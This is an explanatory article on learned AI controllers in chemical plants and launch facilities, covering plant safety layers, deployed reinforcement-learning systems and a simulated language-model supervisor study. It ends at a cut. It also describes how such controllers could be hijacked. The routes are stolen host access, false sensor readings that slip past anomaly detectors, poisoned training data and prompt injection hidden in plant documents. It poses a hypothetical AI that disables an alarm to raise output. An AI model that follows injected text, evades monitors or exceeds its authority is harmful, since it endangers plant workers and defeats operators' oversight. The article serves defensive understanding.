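# AI control of chemical plants and launch facilities: how a hijack could cause an explosion or an unauthorised launch, and what prevents it

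## What runs a chemical plant or a launch site?

Chemical plants and rocket launch sites keep large amounts of energy in one place, as reactive chemicals, compressed gas or propellant. Both depend on computers to release that energy at the right rate and time. Most of those computers follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, but some sites now also use artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn their behaviour from data. Someone could take over or mislead such a model, or the model could act beyond what its operators allowed. Either could lead to an explosion or an unauthorised launch. The likelihood depends heavily on the conventional equipment around the AI, most of which is older and much simpler.

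Operational technology (OT) is engineers' term for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the term OT to door locks and air conditioning as well as refineries.

### One reactor, from sensor to valve

Some plants make chemicals in batches in a stirred steel tank, using a reaction that gives off heat. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says workers usually fill the tank at room temperature, heat it while stirring, hold it at the reaction temperature until the reaction finishes, then cool and empty it. During the hold, cooling water has to carry away the heat from the reaction. If the cooling fails while unreacted material is still in the tank, the reaction continues and the temperature rises.

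A sensor in the tank measures the temperature and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls valves, pumps or motors. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates how far to open the cooling valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the sensor takes another reading. Such loops repeat every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet this timing reliably, which is one reason to automate these loops.

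The PLC acts only on the readings it receives from the tank. *Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends measuring the torque on the stirrer rather than the speed of its shaft, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns at the proper speed. If only the speed were measured, the screen would look normal while the tank shed less and less heat. A learned model given the same signal would have the same problem.

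### From the valve to the head office

More computers sit above the PLC, and they are usually mapped with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. The model sorts a company's machines into six levels, numbered from the equipment upwards.

| Level | What sits there | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Temperature and pressure sensors, cooling valve, stirrer motor |
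| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that positions the valve |
| 2 | Local supervision | Control-room screens where operators watch the batch and enter setpoints |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Production scheduling, and the "historian", a database of past readings |
| 4 | Business network of the site | Office computers, email, orders |
| 5 | Enterprise network | Servers that the whole company shares |

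A customer's order in the sales system becomes a production schedule, then a recipe, then a few setpoints (target values), and finally a valve position. Chemical plants commonly handle the last steps with a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers on the same site. Some control loops also take their setpoint from another loop. A person or program with authority over setpoints can therefore move a lot of equipment without commanding any valve directly.

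The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out in *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* that machines at lower levels have more direct access to the process and fewer defences of their own. (ICS stands for industrial control systems.) These machines rely on the network around them for protection. The most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4, where the plant meets the office. Companies once kept the two physically disconnected, but according to the SANS Institute this "air gap" rarely exists today, because businesses want live plant data for billing and planning. Many have a buffer zone instead, often labelled Level 3.5. *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation* (Garton, 2019) notes that the original model had no such level and calls it essential now that office and plant networks are converging.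 NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a control screen at Level 2.

The Purdue model still provides a common vocabulary for industrial networks, although it was never a security design and some specialists think cloud services and remote access mean it no longer describes real networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 of the model. It places large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

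### The system that runs the reactor and the system that stops it

Everything described so far belongs to the basic control system, the controllers that keep a process running normally. According to HSE's *Functional safety*, engineers normally design this system for flexible operation and maximum production, "rather than to prevent accidents", and its failure often leads to them.

In December 2007, T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. The first step of the process gave off hydrogen, and a control valve on a one-inch vent line released enough of it to hold the pressure at the setpoint of 50 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric. Then the cooling proved inadequate. According to Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021), the hotter mixture made hydrogen faster than the vent line could release it, and the rising heat set off a further reaction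 in the solvent that nobody had known about. The pressure reached 400 psi, at which a rupture disk was set to burst and relieve the vessel, but the reactor still exploded. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) reports that the operator had someone telephone the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 pm, and that the vessel burst at 1:33, killing four people and throwing debris up to a mile.

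The T2 explosion was an accident. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed a runaway reaction, probably caused by the poor cooling system, and noted that the company had not recognised the hazards of its own process (CSB, 2009). About ten minutes passed between the call and the explosion, which gives a sense of the time available. The case also shows that equipment may be unable to reach a setpoint, since the vent valve was already working at its limit.

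Plants therefore have a second system, the safety instrumented system (SIS), with dedicated sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down independently of the basic control system. The SIS acts only when a measurement crosses a hard limit, and then it carries out an automatic shutdown called a trip. On a reactor like T2's, engineers might set the limit at some pressure well above 50 psi and well below 400 psi, and have the trip close any hydrogen-producing feeds and start emergency cooling. The trip drives the reactor towards a condition called its safe state. HSE says that a trip should not normally reset itself, so the reactor stays shut down until someone has checked it. A related device, the interlock, acts earlier by blocking dangerous commands, such as an order to add reactant while the stirrer is off.

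The control system and the SIS are kept separate so that one fault is less likely to disable both. If they shared a sensor and it broke, it could mislead the controller and also keep the trip from detecting the danger. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group named after the international standard for such equipment, gives reducing these common-cause failures as a reason for separation. Separation should also mean that an intruder, or an AI that has gone wrong at Level 2, can't control the trip just by controlling the cooling valve. The degree of separation varies between plants. NIST describes older safety systems as physically and logically isolated, while some modern ones exchange data with the control system or are even part of the same product. The SIS is one of several safeguards, and engineers estimate how often each one fails when needed.

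Stopping a process can also be dangerous. Many processes have a passive safe state, in which the power is off and the valves are closed, and a spring moves each valve to its safe position if the signal is lost. But cutting the power to a hot reactor in mid-batch would also stop the cooling water and the stirring, which is how some runaway reactions begin. Keeping such a reactor safe may require continued action, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that halts the reaction. HSE warns that these protections depend on power and water supplies that can fail at the same time as other systems.

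### The same questions on a launch pad

A launch site uses a comparable chain of sensors, controllers and valves to prepare and launch a rocket, in a strict order and only once. For Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon, crews cleared the pad before fuelling, and engineers replaced the air in the rocket's cavities with nitrogen, which does not burn. In NASA's (2026) rehearsal schedule, liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen began to flow slowly into the tanks nearly ten hours before launch time. Both boil away constantly, so the ground equipment keeps topping them up while the team checks for leaks.

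People decide whether the countdown enters its last ten minutes. At the rehearsal, the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, gave the "go", and NASA reports that automated systems then took control of the countdown. The main one is the ground launch sequencer, which pressurises the tanks and checks readings from thousands of sensors. According to NASA's timeline, it clears the rocket's onboard sequencer to take over from the ground at 33 seconds before liftoff, and commands the main engines to start at 10 seconds. The engines light at 6.36 seconds. At zero the boosters ignite, the cables and hoses detach, and the rocket lifts off. The launch team can hold the count at certain points before liftoff.

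After liftoff, the last safeguard is the flight termination system, which ends the flight of a rocket that endangers people, usually by destroying the rocket or shutting off its thrust. It acts either on a command from the ground or on rules programmed on board.

Operators usually make a chemical plant safe by stopping it. A rocket on the pad is far safer while its engines are unlit, though full tanks can still leak and burn. Once it is flying, it cannot be stopped harmlessly, because it either carries on or comes down in pieces. Ignition is dangerous even when the rocket is not meant to leave the pad. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral on 28 May 2026 during a static fire, a test that runs the engines while the rocket stays clamped down. In Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dave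 Limp, points to the main oxygen valve of one engine. Much of a launch site's protection therefore consists of preventing ignition until everyone concerned has agreed to it, while most of a reactor's consists of being able to shut it down in time.

The US Air Force also uses "launch facility" to mean an unstaffed underground silo that holds a nuclear missile. The crew works in a separate control centre miles away. At these sites, the event to prevent is an unauthorised launch, and a missile in flight cannot be called back.

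### Safety, security and learned AI

Safety and security have different meanings in this field. Safety means that the equipment does no physical harm. Security means that nobody accesses, alters or blocks the computers and data without authorisation. T2 was a failure of safety with no breach of security, while a thief who copies a plant's recipes breaches security but causes no physical harm. The two can also conflict. An office can install a software patch overnight, but a plant may have to test it first and schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead, so it may run for a long time with a known weakness. NIST considers a security measure unacceptable if it impairs safety.

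The other distinction is between fixed-rule automation and learned AI. The PLC on the reactor runs logic that an engineer wrote and can read back line by line, and the same readings and internal state produce the same output. The countdown sequencer is also automation of this kind. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, and its makers often cannot say exactly why it gave a particular answer. Language models usually add deliberate randomness, so the same question can get different replies. An AI agent also takes actions on its own by sending commands to other software. CISA counts some fixed logic, including certain safety systems, as AI that does not learn, but in what follows "AI controller" means only a learned model, including a language model, whose output changes setpoints, valves or control logic. A model that only predicts when a pump will wear out is not an AI controller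 unless something acts on its prediction automatically.

### What counts as a hijack

A hijack happens when an AI controller, or the equipment it controls, serves a purpose its operators did not authorise. It takes three forms, all of which the reactor can illustrate.

- **An outsider takes control.** An intruder gains command of the AI controller, or of the equipment beneath it, and raises the temperature setpoint.
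- **The AI is misled.** The model still works as built and still answers to its operators, but someone has fed it false readings, corrupted its training data, or planted text that it treats as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection. It raises the setpoint because the information in front of it points that way.
- **The AI exceeds its authority.** No outsider is involved. Operators ask for more output per batch, and the model, which has permission to adjust the cooling, also switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting production.

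These categories may overlap in real cases, since an intruder could break in to mislead the model. A malfunction, such as a worn sensor or a model that grows less accurate as the process changes, is not a hijack, though it could damage a reactor just as badly. The remedies also differ. Stronger passwords may keep an outsider away from the controls, but they don't stop a model with legitimate access from misusing it. A pressure trip acts at the same limit whoever or whatever raised the pressure, provided its sensor, logic and valves work and are separate from the control system.

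## How well does AI control a chemical plant today?

Since early 2022, except during maintenance, a learned model has been adjusting two valves on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. ENEOS Materials was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022.

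### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, because swings can spoil the product. The column also needs heat, partly from waste heat and partly from costly steam. The same two valves affect both the level and the heat supply. Staff had tried to automate the valves with the plant's distributed control system and with advanced process control, software that coordinates several control loops using a mathematical model of the process. Neither worked well enough, partly because of changes in the weather, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators therefore reset the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

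Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplies the plant's control system, offered an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The company had developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, according to the trade magazine Automation World. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. Engineers choose the scoring rule, known as the reward function. Because such a program makes many mistakes early in training, the engineers built a simulator of the column from plant data and trained the model there.

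For about six months after that, the model only proposed valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Then the companies connected it to the valves. It ran the two valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. The operators were uneasy at first. One plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

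The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the model used 40% less steam than manual control to hold the liquid level. This figure does not include the site's other steam use. The model keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reduce that to 2%. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the model in March 2023. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, told a Yokogawa users' conference that it had run for more than four years without any problems caused by the model.

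All these figures come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. None of the accounts includes the underlying measurements, and they don't fully agree. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Yokogawa's later account says a new and more stable version started work after the shutdown, in April 2022. The accounts may differ only in wording, but an outsider can't tell how much retuning the model needed. Also, 840 hours is too short to reveal much about failures that happen once in several years.

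Even so, four years of routine use is good evidence that a learned model can do a job that conventional automation had failed to do at this plant. The job is narrow, and Sakura says the company chose it deliberately, leaving alone the loops that already worked well. The model can move two valves within fixed limits. Sakura says "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the model off and return to ordinary control.

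### Larger units and more plants

A separate system controls more equipment at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group. ENEOS built the system with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Since January 2023 it has run a butadiene extraction unit with 363 sensors, adjusting nine valves at once to keep 13 quantities, such as temperatures and flows, in range (ENEOS, 2023). In January 2024 the partners extended the approach to the unit that distils crude oil, which has 930 sensors, 13 valves and 24 controlled quantities, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). The AI also keeps this unit steady when the refinery switches crude oils, which upsets conditions throughout the column. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation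 and more economical, stable and efficient than manual control, but gives no percentages.

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several cooperating agents running its FKDPP algorithm were directly controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a liquid called amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, so the process is more hazardous than holding a liquid level. The engineers had again trained the agents on a simulator, and they introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

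At the Big West refinery, a reinforcement-learning system from Imubit controls a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquids. *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, says the system adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and a temperature at the top, where condensed liquid returns, to prevent flooding and improve yield. The refinery has since installed Imubit's closed-loop optimisation across the site. "Closed loop" means that the software's output goes to the plant without a person entering it, so these systems all count as AI controllers.

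Plants may soon need less custom engineering to do the same. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a product announcement in Japanese, the version of its CENTUM control system that went on sale on 19 November 2026 has AI functions built in as standard, including support for AI control. In June 2026 its competitor Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a product aimed at autonomous control room operations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) links it to the petrochemical company Borouge International. Such announcements show what companies intend to sell but provide little evidence of how well the products work.

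The reinforcement-learning systems in Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Big West each learned one task on a model of one unit, but control-room staff have a broader job. When something breaks, they must work out what happened from a screen full of alarms and choose a response, sometimes to a fault they have never seen. JSR and Yokogawa acknowledged after the 2022 test that veteran operators still had to step in often. Some researchers think language models could take over part of this work.

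### A language model in charge of a simulated plant

The most detailed test so far used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a common test problem since 1993. Gases react in a reactor and give off heat. A condenser and a separator draw off the liquid product, a stripper purifies it, and a compressor returns the unreacted gas to the reactor. The plant is unstable and drifts towards its limits if nothing controls it. Because gas circulates, the effects of a change in one vessel can return to it through the others hours later.

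In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), Khalid Alhazmi of the petrochemical company SABIC placed language models above a simulated plant's ordinary controllers, roughly in the role of a control-room operator. Earlier experiments had mostly used language models as advisers or tested them on a single piece of equipment, without comparing them with a full conventional control system.

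The software called on the model whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, the model received a summary of the plant's condition. For each safety limit the summary included an estimate of the time left, which is the remaining margin divided by the current rate of change. The model then had to choose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could:

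- move any of nine setpoints, such as the production rate, the reactor pressure or the level in a vessel;
- switch on extra control loops that engineers had already designed;
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25%;
- do nothing, or order an orderly shutdown.

It could not command a valve directly. Every proposal also had to pass an automatic checker. The checker first compared the proposal with fixed rules on how far and how often each setpoint could move. For changes to setpoints or control loops, it then copied the plant into a second simulator and ran the copy forward for six hours, once with the proposed action and once without. It vetoed the action if the simulation showed any of the following:

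- the action would cause a trip that would not otherwise happen within the six hours;
- the action would bring an expected trip forward by more than six minutes;
- the reactor pressure would come within 25 kilopascals (kPa) of its 3,000 kPa limit, and at least 1 kPa closer than if the model did nothing;
- the reactor temperature would come within 3°C of its 175°C limit, and at least 1°C closer than if the model did nothing.

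The checker had no such margin for liquid levels, so it would block a move that emptied a vessel within six hours but not one that left it nearly empty. After a veto, the model could revise its proposal once. If the revision was also rejected, the software took no action.

Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. In five, the plant would withstand the disturbance by itself, so the right response was to leave it alone. In another five, the reactor pressure would reach its limit without intervention. The last three required a different grade of product, which the simplest controllers could not deliver. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times on each system, with different random noise in the measurements each time (three "seeds"), for 39 runs, or episodes, per system. Alhazmi tested Claude Sonnet 5 twice, at high and low reasoning effort, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash once each, for 156 episodes in all.

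For comparison, the same 39 episodes ran under three systems without a language model. "Reduced control" had only the basic loops. This is realistic because plants often run with their composition analysers out of service or their advanced loops in manual. "Full control" added the loops that correct the mix of reactants and cut production as the pressure nears its limit. A "scripted supervisor" had the same summary, actions and checker as the language models, but followed nine fixed rules for responding to alarms.

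| System | Trips in 39 episodes | Needless interventions in 15 episodes | Correct final diagnoses in 39 episodes | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
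| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The language models started every episode with reduced control beneath them, and they prevented nearly all of the trips that occurred under reduced control alone. The plant tripped in 3 of the models' 156 episodes. The 15 trips under reduced control alone are not a natural failure rate, because Alhazmi had set the disturbances so that reduced control would trip in exactly those episodes. Full control, which is ordinary engineering from the 1990s, never tripped and made more product than any of the models. Nine fixed rules also avoided every trip. The models' rescues relied on control loops they could switch on, which were already capable of recovering the plant in the cases tested.

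The models were much better than the fixed rules at working out what had gone wrong, though they often changed their diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort started with the right diagnosis in only 10 of 39 episodes and ended with it in 26. In 22 episodes, it reached the right diagnosis and did not change it afterwards.

The models' most common fault was acting when they should have waited. They intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that required no action, although they had been instructed to show restraint and given a six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. The plant kept running in 39 of those 40 episodes. Alhazmi recommends a fixed gate that blocks any intervention while the forecast stays within limits. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a cautious version of this gate left the model in charge for only about 41% of the running time, and operators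 covered the rest. A gate this cautious would therefore remove much of the autonomy that a company would be paying for.

A model's performance also depends on what the summary contains. In one scenario, the plant had to switch to a different grade of product, and Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing, leaving the composition 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary included the target and the measurement but not the difference between them. Once Alhazmi added the difference, the model brought the composition to within 0.2 points of the target.

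### How five acceptable moves shut the plant down

In the fortieth needless intervention, GLM-5.2 tripped the plant. The composition of one feed varied at random from the second hour of the episode. The basic controllers could cope with this, and the reactor pressure stayed near its normal 2,705 kPa. But GLM-5.2 diagnosed several simultaneous faults and took five actions between hours 4.0 and 9.6. It switched on the loops that cut production near the pressure limit, reduced production by 25%, switched on the loops that correct the mix of reactants, and changed the setpoints for the reactor and its pressure.

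Each of these actions was acceptable by itself and had passed the checker, but together they caused a slow surge of liquid through the connected vessels. The stripper drained until its low-level interlock stopped the plant at hour 16.5.

The timing helps explain why the checker approved these actions. It tested each one separately, so when it approved the first, it could not account for the four that followed. Its forecast for the last action, at hour 9.6, ended at about hour 15.6, roughly an hour before the trip. Liquid levels also had no required margin, so a stripper that was draining but not yet empty broke no rule.

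The other two trips also involved the liquid level in the stripper. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a feed imbalance for a sticking valve, and adjusted vessel levels before switching on the loops that would have fixed the problem. The actions it carried out had also passed the checker. In the other, GLM-5.2 found the right cause and remedy, but half an hour later it wrongly changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed and overfilled the stripper.

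In these trips, the interlock shut down the simulated plant and there was no explosion. A real plant would lose production and face the ordinary risks of stopping and restarting. The study can't show what would happen if an interlock failed, because the simulated ones always work. The trips also weren't hijacks, since nobody had misled the models and they stayed within their permissions.

It is also unclear how much the checker contributed. Alhazmi repeated Claude Sonnet 5's 39 high-effort episodes without the six-hour simulation, then without any checker, and the plant still never tripped. The simulation had not vetoed any of the model's 468 decisions in the original runs. A checker may matter more for a weaker or hijacked model, but this experiment did not test a hijacked one.

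The results come from one simulated plant. Both the checker and the models' forecasting tool had access to the plant's exact state, including the disturbance under way. In a real plant, they would have to rely on noisy measurements and estimates. Alhazmi chose this design so that no failure could be blamed on a poor forecast, but it probably makes the success rates optimistic. Each model also had only one attempt at each combination of scenario and noise, which is too few to rank the models reliably. No human operators took the same test, so the study does not show whether a language model would do better or worse than they would.

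### Recovering from faults

Researchers at Imperial College London have given language models smaller tasks. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used a laboratory rig with two small heaters, one of which had a fan blowing on it. GPT-3.5 had to keep the average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power. They compared it with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the standard feedback formula in industrial control loops. They describe the two as performing similarly, but GPT-3.5's average error was about 35% larger on the rig and about three times as large in a simulated version.

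The models' written reasoning shows where some of the errors came from. In one case a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and in another it ignored the heat escaping into the room. A model on the physical rig also took an average of 34 seconds to decide, while the temperature kept changing.

In a second experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz simplified recovery from a fault to finding a route through a map of permitted plant states. GPT-4o found a valid route every time when software pointed out its mistakes and let it try again up to five times. A small Llama model failed on most of the larger maps and often repeated routes that the software had just rejected. By late 2026 all these models were well behind the best available, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do.

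A follow-up with Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), simulated a system closer to the reactor described earlier. The researchers gave a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket three faults: a weakening pump, a cooling valve stuck nearly closed, and a build-up of deposits that slowed heat removal. The language model proposed new setpoints, a simulator tested them, and fixed rules accepted or rejected the result. If the model ran out of attempts, a conventional fallback took over, and the researchers counted the run as a failure.

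GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 23. They differed most when the cooling valve stuck. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the reactor in all ten of those runs, usually after about two corrections, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only four. When deposits built up, the temperature kept rising even with cooling at its maximum. The model then reduced the feed, which lowered production somewhat but made the reaction produce less heat.

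Recovery took around 50 seconds, which is fast enough for many slow processes but far too slow for a system that must respond in milliseconds. A harder limit, according to Vyas and colleagues, is that a simulator can test a remedy only against faults someone has already modelled. A simulator built on T2 Laboratories' own understanding of its process would have left out the solvent reaction, so a remedy that could not work might have passed the test.

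## How could an AI controller be hijacked?

The language models in Alhazmi's simulated plant always received untampered measurements. An attacker could falsify such measurements, or compromise the computer that hosts the model, the data used to train it, the documents it reads or the supplier that updates it. An AI agent can also exceed its task without an attacker.

### Stolen access to the host computer

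An AI controller runs on a computer in the plant or in a supplier's data centre. Someone who steals a login to that computer can send commands that appear to come from the model. The model may continue to receive accurate readings and calculate sensible setpoints while the plant receives different ones. The intruder could also change only the target the model tries to reach.

Network monitoring may miss a hijacked controller, because the commands come from a familiar machine that sends commands all day. Operators may miss it too. Odd valve moves worried the Yokkaichi operators at first, but probably worry them less after four years of good results.

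CISA recommends conventional protection, including access control, auditing and encryption. Limits on the model's output also constrain the intruder if the plant's control system enforces them, but the intruder may be able to remove limits that are part of the software on the stolen computer.

### False sensor readings

If an AI controller receives false readings, the model works as designed but responds to conditions that do not exist. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) explains that chemical processes are sensitive to false data because feedback control depends on live measurements, and that controllers built from data increase this dependence.

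*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who replaces the controller's measurements with signals that suggest safe, stable operation. Many reinforcement-learning controllers have no explicit model of the plant to check readings against, which makes the deception harder to detect. The paper's detection method catches the attack with high probability, but only under an "information advantage" condition.

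Learned controllers can cope with corrupted measurements better than some other designs. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple plant with one input and one output, and corrupted its measurements with a growing drift, extra noise or a frozen value. A conventional controller that reinforcement learning continuously retuned had a lower average error than two other adaptive designs.

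The reward function made a large difference. A controller rewarded for any fall in the squared error from one step to the next trained quickly but withstood attacks less well than one rewarded for a fall in *V* = *e*² + λ*I*², where *e* is the current error, *I* is the error accumulated over time and λ sets the weight of the second term. The plant was far simpler than a chemical reactor, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a large unit would behave.

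Some readings come from a learned model called a soft sensor, which estimates something hard to measure, such as product purity, from easier measurements such as temperature and flow. In *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe soft sensors that are accurate but vulnerable to deliberately crafted inputs, and propose training them on such inputs as a defence.

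Plants can also run a separate detector that learns normal operation and flags departures from it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and on recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to both datasets, scaled to each plant's normal ranges. Each detector was allowed to raise false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

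The table shows the percentage of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The disturbances were well outside normal operation but too small to set off an ordinary limit alarm.

| Disturbance | Simulator: classical statistics | Simulator: neural network | Real facility: classical statistics | Real facility: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
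| Loss of precision and added noise | 100 | 79 | 100 | 0 |
| Related readings shifted together | 100 | 41 | 100 | 2 |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 100 | 1 | 100 | 12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Artificial oscillation in flows | 100 | 34 | 6 | 1 |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neural networks did much worse on the real facility, while the older statistical methods kept nearly all of their performance. No detector flagged the replayed readings, presumably because those readings had once been genuine. One of the statistical methods measures only how fast readings change, so it did no better than chance when a reading shifted by a constant amount, and it rated a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one.

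These percentages do not measure how many attacks would go unnoticed, since one flagged reading may be enough to alert someone. The sodium facility ran at a steady state almost all the time, which suits simple statistics. Blakely expects neural networks to do better during startups and product changes. The cause of the drop is uncertain because the two plants differ in other ways besides one being real and the other simulated.

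Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about success on simulators. *Research Progress on Data-Driven Industrial Fault Diagnosis Methods* describes a neural network that could distinguish three stealthy sensor attacks from ordinary faults, but it was also tested on the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

A capable attacker might design disturbances to evade the detectors, which Blakely's were not designed to do. In *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection*, standard industrial intrusion detectors caught 28% of attacks designed to evade detection, while a hardened system caught 68%. The test was strict because an attack counted as successful if it went undetected for one second.

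### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens before the controller goes into service. Someone alters the records that engineers use to design it, so the engineers build a faulty controller while following their normal procedure.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) analyses this mathematically, using a simplified plant whose next state is *Ax* + *Bu*. Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the controller's action, and *A* and *B* describe the plant. The controller chooses *u* = *Kx*, so each step multiplies the state by *A* + *BK*. Disturbances die away only if every eigenvalue of that matrix has a magnitude less than one.

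The engineer chooses *K* using the altered records. The paper counts an attack as effective only if every *K* the engineer might choose, within stated assumptions, makes the real plant unstable, so the attacker does not need to know the engineer's design method. The analysis covers a linear plant with a fixed *K*, which is much simpler than the learned models at Yokkaichi or Kawasaki. It does not show how easily anyone could get access to a real company's records.

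Once in service, a poisoned controller receives true readings and responds to them wrongly. If it is unstable, growing swings in temperature or pressure would reveal the problem. Poisoning that affects only rare conditions would be harder to find. Simulator tests may miss it if engineers built the simulator from the same poisoned records. A trial period in which the model only proposes settings can help operators spot bad ones, but only in the conditions that occur during the trial.

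CISA advises companies to know where their training data is and to control who can change it. It also warns that collecting operating data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

### Instructions hidden in text

Language models are also open to prompt injection, because they receive both instructions and information as text. An attacker may not need access to the model or its users. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place text in a document, email, web page or database record that the agent will read. The survey cites tests of coding agents in which such attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time.

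A plant has many documents in which an attacker could hide instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five language models on six industrial paperwork tasks, including summarising the hazards in a supplier's safety data sheet and writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The models followed unauthorised instructions in 65% of 3,000 trials. The rate was 57% when the instructions were in the source document and 73% when they were at the end of the prompt.

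Instructions succeeded in 11% of trials with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and in 90% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The most effective instructions told the model to replace a true fact with a false one, which worked in 97% of the work-order trials. Claude Sonnet followed 45% of these but ignored nearly all the other kinds. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to change a fact resembles an ordinary correction, so the model is less likely to refuse it.

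The resulting work order may look normal, and nothing unusual happens on the network. A reader would notice the false information only by checking it against another source, which is the defence the researchers recommend. The experiment used invented documents and connected no model to a plant, so it measured false paperwork, not physical effects. Four of the five models were well behind the best available in late 2026. Plants may still choose small models that can run on site without an internet connection, and the three small open models in the test were the easiest to mislead.

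Limiting what the model reads removes much of this risk. Alhazmi's summaries of plant measurements left little room for text written by outsiders. A model that searches manuals and maintenance notes for the cause of a fault has more information but is also more exposed to such text.

### A tampered model or supplier update

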